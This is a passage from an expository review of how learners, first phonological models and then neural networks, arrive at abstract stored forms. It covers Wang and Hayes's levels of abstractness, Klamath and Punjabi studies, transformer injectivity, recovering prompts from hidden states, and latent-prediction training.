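| D | A combination of sounds from different pronunciations | /tɛlɛgɹæf/, with vowels from both "telegraph" and "telegraphy" |
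| E | A combination that may include a new sound, if each of its features occurs in some pronunciation | A long unstressed vowel, from a long stressed one and a short unstressed one |

The lowest level, A, permits only the phonetic properties that never vary, which Wang and Hayes consider too strict. They did not test the highest level, F, because it allows a vast number of candidates.

Seediq, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, shows how level D differs from level C. The stem for "hold" is [pemux] on its own, [pumex] before one suffix and [pumux] before two. Stress always falls on the second-to-last syllable of the word, so it moves when a suffix follows, and some unstressed vowels turn into [u]. Level C offers these three pronunciations as candidates. Level D lines them up sound by sound, finds two positions where the vowel can be [e] or [u], and takes every combination:

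/pemux/, /pemex/, /pumux/, /pumex/.

The only new candidate is /pemex/, which is also the only one that gives all three pronunciations through regular vowel weakening. No single pronunciation shows both of its vowels.

At level D, the number of candidates is the product of the number of choices at each position. Two choices at each of k positions give 2ᵏ candidates, so three alternating positions give 8 and ten would give 1,024. At level C, the number of candidates cannot exceed the number of different pronunciations.

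### How the learner works

The program receives whole words with labels such as "cat, plural", without marked boundaries between word parts. It then proceeds in five steps.

1. It tries every way of dividing the words and keeps the division that makes the pronunciations of each word part most alike. Splitting [beda] into [be] and [da] would make "cat" sound less like its singular [bet], and would give the plural ending a different shape from the [a] in other words.
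2. It lines up the pronunciations of each word part and lists the sounds that alternate, such as [t] with [d].
3. It builds the candidate underlying forms that the chosen level permits, and gives the candidates for each word part equal probability.
4. For each candidate, it generates possible pronunciations by swapping sounds on the list of alternations. For Catalan, this gave 14,130 pairs of underlying and surface forms.
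5. It estimates how probable each underlying form is, given the current weights of the constraints, and then finds the best weights given those probabilities. It repeats this until the likelihood, the probability it assigns to the training words, stops improving noticeably.

As with Pseudo-German, the researchers supply the constraints. The back-and-forth in the fifth step is called expectation-maximisation. Each half finds the best answer given the other half, but together they can settle on a local optimum, a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

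Wang and Hayes ran this program on several languages at different levels.

| Language | Training data | Lowest level that works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalan | 33 stems in four forms each | B″ |
| Tangale (Nigeria) | 12 nouns, alone and with suffixes | C |
| Seediq | 15 stems in three forms each | D |
| Paka-20 (invented) | Four stems, each with four suffixes | E |

The program succeeds on Catalan at every level because the feminine shows each stem in full. It chose the feminine stem as the underlying form for all 33 words. It also handled exceptions in the training data, where three quarters of the stems that end in /n/ lose it in the masculine singular, by learning a probability of just under 75% for the loss.

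In Tangale, no single slot is enough. The noun for "truth" is [ŋuli] on its own but loses its last vowel before a suffix, so only the bare noun shows the vowel. The noun for "berry" is [tugat] on its own but has a [d] in [tugadi] "the berry", so only a form with a suffix shows the voicing. Level C lets the learner choose a different slot for each noun.

For Seediq, the program fails at level C. It divides the probability equally between /pemux/ and /pumex/, and each gives some wrong pronunciations. At level D, it assigns nearly all the probability to /pemex/.

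Paka-20 is one of a family of small languages that linguists designed to test learners. Its stem for "cat" has a long stressed vowel in some words and a short unstressed one in others. The underlying vowel must be long, because the stem for "dog" always has a short vowel. It must also be unstressed, because certain suffixes take the stress from the stem for "cat" but not from the stem for "bat". Yet no speaker of Paka-20 would pronounce a long unstressed vowel. Wang and Hayes are not certain that any real language has this pattern, although linguists have suggested that Hittite does.

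The extra freedom of levels D and E did not stop the program from learning the languages that need less.

### Where the search gets stuck

Wang and Hayes invented a level called Z to test whether more freedom could do harm. It starts from a stem's pronunciations and lets each sound in them be replaced by any sound it alternates with anywhere in the language.

For the Tangale noun "berry", levels C to E give two candidates, /tugat/ and /tugad/. At level Z, each of the five sounds has two options. For example, the first consonant can be /t/ or /d/. Each vowel can be present or absent, because elsewhere in Tangale vowels appear in some forms of a morpheme and are missing from others. This gives 2⁵ = 32 candidates, including /dukat/ and /tgd/. At level Z, the number of candidates therefore grows with the length of the word, even if most of its sounds are the same in all its forms.

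The program learned Tangale almost perfectly at level C but not at level Z. For "berry" on its own, it gave the correct [tugat] a probability of 25% and gave [tugado], with an extra vowel, 75%. For "your berry", it produced [tugatko] instead of [tugadgo] a quarter of the time. It also made errors in Catalan, where it split the probability for the stem of "plain" evenly between /klar/ and /kla/ and didn't learn that speakers delete the /r/.

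Wang and Hayes suggest that the many remote candidates cause the trouble. Early in learning, forms like /tgd/ still have some probability, so the program adjusts its weights to make even these imaginary forms come out as the right pronunciations. Those weights don't suit the real form, and by then any single change would make the results worse.

This failure came from the search and does not prove that Tangale is unlearnable with so many candidates. The correct analysis was among the options and scored higher on the objective, with a log likelihood of 0 (the maximum) against −4.49 for the solution the program found. The program found the right weights when the researchers entered the correct underlying forms by hand, and found the correct forms when they entered the right weights. A second set of starting weights led to the same errors, but a different search method might avoid them.

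Wang and Hayes might not count such a method as an improvement. They want a program that succeeds where children succeed and fails where children fail, so a failed search could be evidence about people. That would require evidence that children fail in the same places, and Wang and Hayes don't report any Tangale speakers who say [tugado]. Their program also did well at level E, so the experiments with level Z don't explain why they think the human limit may be as low as C. Their evidence for that limit comes from language change.

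### Evidence from language change

When one generation's speech contains a pattern that calls for abstract forms, the next generation may learn a different pattern that doesn't. Linguists call this restructuring. One of Kiparsky's examples comes from Mongolian, which has vowel harmony: suffix vowels match the stem's vowels in whether the tongue is at the front or the back of the mouth. A sound change turned the back vowel [ɯ] into the front vowel [i], but the affected stems at first kept their back-vowel suffixes. A learner could have explained this by storing /ɯ/ in those stems. Instead, later speakers gave the stems front-vowel suffixes, so a hidden /ɯ/ was no longer needed to explain the suffixes.

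Wang and Hayes list several similar developments. In the decades between two linguists' descriptions of Yowlumne, a language of California, it moved towards patterns that need less abstract forms. In Urhobo, a Nigerian language for which one analysis posits three abstract vowels, the system is breaking down among younger speakers.

Seediq provides the most detailed case. Jennifer Kuo's research suggests that present-day speakers store the bare form, /pemux/, rather than /pemex/, and work out the stressed vowel of the suffixed form by copying the stressed vowel of the bare one. For example, [pemux] "hold" becomes [pumexan] with one suffix. The vocabulary already favoured matching vowels, and over time speakers extended the pattern to stems that originally didn't have it. In a wug test, Kuo's participants even copied [a], which creates alternations that no existing Seediq word has.

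Wang and Hayes repeated their Seediq simulation with a constraint that favours vowel copying and a more realistic vocabulary, which covered all 25 combinations of two stem vowels and included a few invented words for combinations that restructuring has removed. At level D, the program matched the training data very closely and gave the copying constraint a weight near zero, because composite forms like /pemex/ already accounted for the vowels. Such a learner would have kept the old language unchanged. At level C, the program could not store those forms, so it relied on copying and produced restructured words much like those Kuo documented.

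The stricter learner fits the old data less well but predicts the change better. This is stronger evidence about people than the Tangale failure. Still, the researchers gave the program the copying constraint by hand, and their other cases, including Lakhota, Old Irish and Yidiɲ, are also languages that restructured. A fuller test would include languages whose speakers have kept a pattern that needs level D, to find out why some patterns last and others don't.

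Wang and Hayes say a firm answer would be premature, but their best guess is level C or lower. Some colleagues suggested that children might normally keep to one level and go higher only when the data strongly support it. Wang and Hayes reply that this would require assuming that children learning Seediq lacked enough data to justify level D, with a similar assumption for each of the other cases.

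### Abstract forms as a last resort

Other researchers have built learners like the ones those colleagues suggested. O'Hara (2017), in *How abstract is more abstract?*, studied Klamath, a language of southern Oregon. In Klamath, "is deep" is [ʔeːwa] and "deep" is [ʔeːwitkʰ]. The stem ends in [i] before the suffix [tkʰ] but has no final vowel before the suffix [a].

Neither pronunciation works as the underlying form. If speakers stored /ʔeːw/ and inserted a vowel before [tkʰ], the vowel should be [a], because Klamath inserts [a] in other verbs in the same position. If they stored /ʔeːwi/ and deleted the /i/, they should also delete it from verbs such as "is a widower", which keep their [i] before both suffixes. A third possibility is /ʔeːwe/. The vowel [e] is common in Klamath but never appears in this position, so a rule could turn /e/ into [i] where deleting it would leave a forbidden consonant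 cluster, and delete it elsewhere.

With only the two pronounced forms as candidates, O'Hara's learner gave each a probability of one half, and its predictions for both words were wrong about half the time. He then added two abstract candidates, one with /e/ and one with /ɪ/, a vowel that Klamath doesn't have. The learner gave the /e/ candidate, /ʔeːwe/, a probability above 99.999%.

Both abstract forms can explain the words equally well, so the preference for /e/ must come from the L2 penalty that O'Hara's learner minimises while fitting the data. The penalty applies to the weights of constraints against changing an underlying sound. In Klamath, the constraint against changing vowel height, the feature that separates /e/ from /i/, already needs a substantial weight because [e] surfaces in other positions. The constraint against changing the feature that separates /ɪ/ from /i/ has no other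 use. The table follows O'Hara's illustration, with rounded weights.

| Constraint against | Weight if the vowel is /e/ | Weight if the vowel is /ɪ/ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| changing vowel height | 45 | 30 |
| deleting a vowel | 40 | 40 |
| changing /ɪ/ to [i] | 0 | 45 |
| Sum of squares | 3,625 | 4,525 |

Using /e/ means raising a weight that is already high, while using /ɪ/ requires a new constraint to have the same effect. The learner is therefore biased toward hidden sounds that the language uses elsewhere, although nobody explicitly built in that bias.

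O'Hara proposes that a learner should consider abstract forms only after the concrete ones have failed, but in these simulations he switched to the abstract forms himself and supplied the candidates. Wang and Hayes got the same result with their program when they added /e/ to the candidates by hand. The difficulty with Klamath is therefore explaining how a learner comes to consider /e/, since it would not be a candidate at any level from B″ to E.

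In Pakistani Punjabi, the penalty on weights isn't enough to choose between abstract forms. Paramore, in *Learning Covert URs via Disparity Minimization* (2025), describes two kinds of nasal vowel that sound the same but behave differently. In [sɑ̃ʋ̃ɑ̃] "breaths", the nasal vowel of the plural ending also makes the sounds before it nasal, up to the initial [s], which blocks the spread. In [tɑʋɑ̃n] "penalty", the second vowel is nasal because an [n] follows, and the sounds before it remain oral. Paramore proposes that the vowel in "penalty" is oral in the underlying form, although speakers never pronounce it that way. Because the word doesn't alternate, a learner can't infer the oral vowel by comparing its pronunciations.

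Paramore gave O'Hara's learner two abstract underlying forms for "penalty", one with a plain oral vowel and one with a rounded oral vowel. The learner gave each a probability of 0.5, because both led to the same constraint weights. He then added a second penalty term, for differences between underlying and surface forms. It counts the features that change in each sound and squares the count, so a vowel that changes only in nasality adds 1 and one that also changes in rounding adds 4. The learner then gave almost all the probability to the form with the plain oral vowel.

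That learner still chose from a short list that Paramore had written. Paramore's later paper responding to Wang and Hayes, *Learning Latent Representations with Progressive Hypothesis Space Expansion*, describes a program that builds the list itself. The program begins with the pronounced forms alone and runs the same kind of back-and-forth search as Wang and Hayes's program. If any training word ends up with a probability below 0.95, it adds underlying forms that differ from some pronunciation in one feature, then two, and so on.

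The program adds only some of these forms. It looks for constraints that the training words violate and whose weights are below the maximum, and it changes only the features that appear in these constraints. For Punjabi, the only such feature is nasality, so the program never considers a rounded vowel.

| | Pronounced forms only | After adding one-feature changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates for "penalty" | 1 | 4 |
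| Probability of [sɑ] "breath" | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Probability of [sɑ̃ʋ̃ɑ̃] "breaths" | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Probability of [tɑʋɑ̃ɳ] "penalty" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first round, the program predicted "breath" and "breaths" poorly, but "penalty" was the word that needed an abstract form. With a nasal vowel stored in "penalty", the program could get that word right only by weakening the constraints that spread nasality, which made its predictions for "breaths" worse. The program therefore expands the candidates for every word, not only the ones it gets wrong.

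The test covered only 30 words and one sound pattern, with constraints Paramore supplied, but it shows that this kind of search can find a form beyond level E if the learner adds candidates gradually. The same strategy should also avoid the trap in Tangale, because the pronounced forms are sufficient there and the program would stop before reaching candidates like /tgd/.

Seediq would be a harder test because Paramore's program might learn an old pattern that Seediq speakers have given up. If the pronounced forms left even one rare stem below the 0.95 threshold, the program would go on to more abstract candidates and might well find /pemex/, which would preserve that pattern. Paramore plans to test the program on more languages, including those of Wang and Hayes. He expects the search to become unmanageable when a pattern requires very abstract forms, and suggests that this limit might help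 explain why speakers reanalyse such patterns.

### Abstract forms that save on listing

A learner can also have a reason to move away from pronounced forms when those forms fit the data perfectly. Belth's program for Turkish stores the most frequent pronunciation of each affix and memorises, as whole words, any words in which the affix sounds different. It keeps doing this as long as the number of exceptions e satisfies

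e ≤ n / ln n,

where n is the number of known words that contain the affix. This threshold is the Tolerance Principle, which the linguist Charles Yang derived from assumptions about how long it takes a speaker to process exceptions.

The Turkish plural suffix is [lar] or [ler], depending on the vowel before it. Suppose a child knows [buzlar] "ices", [kɯzlar] "girls" and [eller] "hands". The limit on exceptions for three words is 3/ln 3, or about 2.7, so one exception is tolerable, and the program stores /lar/ and memorises [eller]. With eight plurals, four with each form, the four exceptions exceed the limit of 8/ln 8, or about 3.8. The program then replaces /lar/ with a form whose vowel has no value for front or back, and a separate program learns the harmony rule that supplies the value.

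The threshold allows 3 exceptions among 8 words, 21 among 100 and 144 among 1,000, so the tolerated share falls from over a third to about a seventh as vocabulary grows. Whether the learner needs an abstract form therefore depends on how many words the learner knows as well as on the pattern.

In a sample of 1,000 words from speech to children, the program gave abstract forms to seven of the ten most frequent affixes. With a vocabulary of that size, it correctly predicted more than 90% of words it had not yet learned. Just over half of its errors came from affixes whose vowels vary but which it had kept concrete. Most of the rest came from applying a rule to exceptional words. For example, it predicted [saatlar] for "watches", but the Turkish word is [saatler]. Children may overextend harmony in the same way.

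However, "abstract" means something different here than in the Klamath and Punjabi studies. Belth's program keeps the features that all pronunciations share and leaves the varying ones blank. This merges [lar] and [ler] without adding a sound or a distinction that speakers never produce. Kenstowicz and Kisseberth placed such forms near the bottom of their scale, at level A′. Belth's success with Turkish is therefore evidence that learners benefit from merging, but not that they can find something like the hidden /e/ of Klamath.

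The trade-off in description length between stating a rule and listing pronunciations offers another trigger. *A conditional learnability argument for constraints on underlying representations* (Rasin and Katzir, 2020) illustrates it with French, where speakers may drop a final [l] or [r] after certain consonants. A child hears both [tabl] and [tab] for "table" and both [arbr] and [arb] for "tree", but only [gar] for "train station". The child could store all five forms, or store only /tabl/, /arbr/ and /gar/ with an optional deletion rule. In the paper's example, the rule takes six symbols and each short form takes three. As with the English contractions, the data term counts against a rule that is too permissive, such as one that lets speakers drop the [r] of [gar].

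The underlying /tabl/ is an ordinary pronunciation, not an abstract form, but the same trade-off can affect which abstract forms a learner would choose. Rasin and Katzir point out that each sound in the lexicon takes more bits when there are more possible sounds. Suppose that a language has eight sounds and a code of three bits for each. Adding a ninth sound that is never pronounced would raise this to four bits each, which adds 5,000 bits to a lexicon of 1,000 words with five sounds each. Reusing an existing sound in a new position would not add these extra bits. A description-length learner with such a code would therefore favor /e/ over /ɪ/, as O'Hara's learner does, although a code with shorter labels for common sounds would weaken the effect.

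Rasin and Katzir mainly argue that, under a range of plausible codes, a description-length learner needs to be able to state language-specific restrictions on its underlying forms. They motivate this with an older example from Chomsky and Halle, in which English speakers accept "blick" as a possible word but reject "bnick". A rule that the consonant after an initial [b], [k] or similar sound must be [l] or [r] shortens the entry of every word that starts this way. A rule against "blick" would shorten only the entry for "brick", which is too little to justify stating the rule. On this account, learners acquire some limits on hidden forms from the data because those limits shorten the lexicon.

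### Stored forms in neural networks

All of these learners store strings of separate sounds, so a researcher can compare an underlying form with the pronunciations and assign it a level. A neural network can instead store a stem as a list of real numbers. The number that represents voicing in the final consonant of Pseudo-German "cat" could then be 0.6, which is between /t/ and /d/. This in-between value is itself the stored form, and the rest of the network determines how it sounds in each context. It differs from a 60% probability that the consonant is /d/, which is how Wang and Hayes's program would represent its uncertainty.

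Such a network has no direct counterpart to a limit like level C or D, because it has no list of candidates to shorten. An engineer could restrict the number of dimensions or penalise distance from the pronounced forms, but even small distances may have large effects if later layers amplify them.

Researchers have therefore looked at which alternations a trained network represents together. Finnish has a family of consonant changes called gradation, as in *katu* "street" and *kadun* "of the street", or *kukka* "flower" and *kukan* "of the flower". In 2021, Silfverberg and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to inflect Finnish words often encoded 17 such changes in a handful of dimensions. Scaling the activations in those dimensions could control whether gradation occurred, so the networks were using this information. These shared dimensions group changes that look different on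 the surface, much as a linguist's rule does, but they don't show that the network stores a single underlying form for each stem.

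## Requiring that the input be recoverable from the representation

An engineer who has no list of candidate forms to limit can still discourage a neural network from merging inputs by requiring that the input be recoverable from the hidden activations. The strength of this requirement depends on the kind of decoder that must recover the input.

### Autoencoders and narrow codes

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder f turns the input x into a code f(x), and a decoder g turns the code back into something of the same kind as x. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average over the data of

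‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. Nobody has to label the data, because each input serves as its own correct output.

If the code is as wide as the input, the encoder can copy the input and the loss falls to zero. Engineers therefore often make the code narrower, or they mask or distort the input and train the network to restore the original. A narrow code loses some information. A four-bit code, for instance, has only 16 values, so at least two of the eighteen Pseudo-German words would have to share one.

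When the code consists of real numbers, the reconstruction loss determines what information the autoencoder discards. Suppose that pictures of cats and dogs vary in two independent ways, background brightness with a variance of 25 and ear shape with a variance of 1. The encoder and decoder are linear, and the code is a single number. The average loss is 1 if the code keeps the brightness and 25 if it keeps the ear shape, so the autoencoder keeps the brightness, even if only the ears distinguish cats from dogs. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, make the general point that reconstruction favours the features that explain most of the input's variance, which are often not the most useful for later tasks.

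### An objective that rewards forgetting

The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, rewards a code for discarding input detail that doesn't help predict the output. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, state the objective as minimising

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z),

where X is the input, Z the code and Y the output. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The constant β sets how much a bit about the output is worth.

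Suppose a recording contains one of two words, spoken by one of two speakers, with all four combinations equally likely. The output is the word.

| What the code keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word and speaker | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Word only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best of these codes merges the two speakers, so the recording can't be reconstructed. At β = 0.5, the best code drops even the bit that identifies the word and represents every input the same way.

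In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that ordinary training follows this objective even when it is not imposed. In their account, networks first gain information about the output and then discard irrelevant information about the input. Later studies found that the second phase can depend on the activation function and that networks can generalise without it. Conklin and colleagues nevertheless report both phases in the pretraining of the seven-billion-parameter language model OLMo2. Smaller models had difficulty compressing information about the input late in training. Across six model families, the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) correlated with benchmark performance.

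These measurements are coarse. Most of the results use single tokens (words or word fragments) in place of the whole text before and after each position. The method also rescales every hidden vector to the same length and softly assigns it to a set of random directions, so two vectors that point almost the same way count as almost the same. A model could compress its input by this measure and still keep every detail in small differences between vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives an architectural reason to expect such details to remain: transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and tend to inhibit compression.

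### Why different prompts have different hidden states

In exact arithmetic, a transformer language model almost certainly loses nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the map from prompts to hidden states is injective, meaning that no two prompts share a hidden state. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on the text up to that point. Its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite.
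- Its components are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

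Under these assumptions, the final hidden states at the last position of any two different prompts differ with probability one.

The proof takes two prompts s and s′ and considers

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where θ stands for the weights and r for the last hidden state. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues need just one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at some earlier word, for example, they can set an attention head to copy information about that word to the last position.

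For a model with a single weight θ, h might be θ²(θ − 1)². The two prompts then collide only if θ is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and a random draw from a normal distribution has zero probability of being either value. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, because the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, so the weight settings that make any pair collide still have zero total volume.

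If the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, a finite number of gradient steps has zero probability of landing on one of these exceptional settings. Each step is a real-analytic map that, outside a set with no volume, can stretch or bend the space of weights but not flatten it, so the weights still have a density afterwards. An engineer can still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input.

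The theorem concerns real numbers, though, and computers store rounded ones. GPT-2 small's last hidden state has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying an arbitrary prompt of 1,024 tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257 takes nearly 16,000 bits, so some prompts of that length must share a hidden state at this precision. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this doesn't show that two sensible texts would ever share one. At 32 bits per number, there are enough possible states for every prompt of that length to have its own.

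Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in GPT-2, Gemma 3 and the four models in the table below. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared about five billion pairs, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two last-position states.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
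| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. They also found none when they stored the weights of several models at only four or eight bits per weight. These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the results suggest that collisions are unlikely to be common in ordinary text.

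### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then does the same for the second token, since the state at the second position depends only on that token and the first, which is now known. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take more than 10⁹³.

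SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour for trying tokens in random order. Recovery still works with noisy hidden states if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower method that reveals more about where recovery gets difficult. At each position, the method starts with an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state approaches the target. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them in order of distance. The paper applies the method to GPT-2 small with ten-token prompts.

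| Source of prompts | Gradient steps, at most | Candidates tested, at most | Prompts recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Web text | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Web text | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Web text | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement in the last row to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of gradient steps also doubled. In a separate comparison with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps were enough for 84%. Testing 10,000 candidates also means searching up to a fifth of the vocabulary. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a test on the same kind of prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster.

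Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie in a crowded region where a small error leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms were much easier to recover. Failures are also detectable, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the target state, and the mismatch carries over to later positions.

Both methods use the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested a harder task by training a new decoder to reconstruct the text from the last position's state alone. For texts of 512 tokens, a decoder for a small transformer trained on next-token prediction identified 5.0% of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7% for an untrained transformer. A new decoder for a transformer trained as an autoencoder identified 33.5%.

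Using a larger model did not help much. From a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder recovered 35% of tokens in texts of 16 tokens but only 5% in texts of 512. According to Badger, this is because predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the previous ones, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in an accessible form.

This is consistent with the injectivity theorem. Badger accepts that language models give different outputs for different inputs in any practical data set, but he counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation. He sets that limit at about 96 hours on one type of graphics processor. A larger decoder or a longer training run might recover more.

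### What exact recoverability leaves open

An injective map can rearrange its inputs in any way as long as it keeps them distinct. It could number the eighteen Pseudo-German words from 1 to 18 in random order, and a decoder with the right lookup table would recover every word. It could also place two inputs a billionth apart, which preserves injectivity but makes almost no difference to the layers that follow. Exact recoverability therefore only prevents a model from giving two inputs the same representation, and still allows it to add hidden distinctions.

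The constraint is stronger if the decoder must be simple. For example, two codes could represent the same four Pseudo-German inputs. In Code A, the first number is 1 for a plural and the second is 1 for "cat". Code B keeps the first number but sets the second to 1 only if exactly one of Code A's numbers is 1.

| Input | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog, singular | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cat, singular | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
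| dog, plural | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| cat, plural | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both codes identify every input. In Code A, the second number alone distinguishes "cat" from "dog". In Code B, the noun is "cat" if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. A linear classifier, such as a single neuron, can compute the noun from Code B for at most three of the four inputs, whatever its weights.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this difference into a measure. They fix a family V of permitted readers and define the usable information that a code Z carries about a variable Y as

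I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average number of bits that any reader in V needs to encode Y without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the same quantity for readers that see Z. If V contains every possible reader, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information, and both codes carry one bit about the noun. If V contains only readers that turn a weighted sum into a probability, code A still carries one bit but code B carries none, because the best such reader does no better on average than giving both nouns a probability of one half.

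Encryption is a more extreme example. An encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computation, but a reader with ordinary computing resources can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message increases its usable information, even though no processing can increase mutual information.

Limited precision has a similar effect to limited computation. Someone could encode the word "cat" as the single number 0.030120, using two digits for each letter's place in the alphabet. A decoder that reads all six digits exactly can recover the word. If noise can shift the number by 0.0001 in either direction, only the first letter is certain. Codes for different inputs must then lie further apart to remain distinguishable, so fewer inputs fit into a given range.

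Requiring simplicity also matters when researchers ask which algorithm a network implements. They may look for an alignment map, a reversible translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They test the map by swapping activations between inputs, as He and colleagues did, and comparing the output with the algorithm's prediction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently complex map can align a network with any algorithm for a task, provided that the network solves the task, its layers are injective and some further conditions hold.

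One experiment tested this on language models that had to complete a sentence by choosing the correct name from two. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, a model with 410 million parameters matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when its weights were random and it couldn't yet do the task. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect match only once the model had finished training. A successful linear map is therefore informative about the network, while the nonlinear map's success may come mostly from the map itself.

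### Predicting latent variables instead of observations

Reconstruction spends capacity on every detail that varies, whether or not it matters. An alternative is to train a network to predict its own latent variables, meaning the codes it computes, for another view of the same input. A joint-embedding method, for example, makes two altered copies x₁ and x₂ of each picture, perhaps by cropping it or changing its colours, and minimises the average of

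‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖².

There is no decoder, and nothing in this loss requires the code to preserve the background, the exact colours or anything else about the input. An encoder can therefore reach a loss of zero by giving every input the same code. This is called collapse, the extreme case of merging. Reconstruction rules it out whenever the inputs differ, because a decoder can't turn one code into many different pictures.

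Joint-embedding methods need another way to avoid giving every picture the same code, and many do this by pushing the codes of different pictures apart. Van Assel and colleagues analyse a version that requires the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ to be the identity matrix, so that each component of the code has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two components is 0. A constant code such as (1, 1) fails, since the product of its components is always 1.

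For linear models, they worked out when each approach ignores irrelevant features. A network trained on labels can learn to ignore them from enough examples. Reconstruction and joint embedding can't, even with unlimited data, unless the engineer alters the training inputs in ways that vary the irrelevant features strongly enough. Reconstruction needs less alteration than joint embedding when the irrelevant features are weak, and more when they are strong, as the background brightness was in the example of cats and dogs.

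Van Assel and colleagues found a matching pattern in deep networks. They compared MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches of an image, with DINO and BYOL, which predict codes, on increasingly corrupted images. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying the images fell by an average of 25% for MAE, 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL. BYOL used a different architecture, so the fairer comparison is between MAE and DINO.

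### How much data latent prediction can save

In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) compare how many examples a learner needs to discover hidden structure when it predicts latent variables rather than observations. Their data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar with L levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol can expand in m ways into a group of s symbols on the level below. In one example, the hidden symbol a becomes either 000 or 101. Such groups are synonyms, because swapping one for the other doesn't affect the rest of the sentence.

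A learner can discover synonyms from the symbols around them. If 000 and 101 both come from a, the same symbols appear near them with the same frequencies. Each random choice between the group and the symbol that the learner tries to predict weakens this signal and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. When the target is always a visible token, the number of these choices increases with every level, and learning the hidden levels below the topmost symbol takes on the order of vmᴸ⁺¹ examples. A learner that has worked out one level can instead predict the hidden symbols of that level. The number of choices then stays the same at every step, and about vm³ examples are enough for all of these levels.

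For v = 16 and m = 8, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give these numbers of examples:

| Hidden levels | Predicting tokens | Predicting latent variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 524,288 | 8,192 |
| 6 | 33,554,432 | 8,192 |

Korchinski and colleagues prove the second result for an algorithm that groups synonyms level by level. The proof assumes that all permitted groups are about equally common and that different hidden symbols have clearly different surroundings.

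They then trained data2vec, an existing method not designed for such grammars. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives a sentence with 15% of its tokens masked and predicts the activations that the teacher computes from the full sentence. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. With four hidden levels, the number of examples needed grew roughly as m to the power of 2.8, close to the predicted 3. For transformers of the same size that predicted masked tokens, the number followed the much steeper token formula, in which the power is 5.

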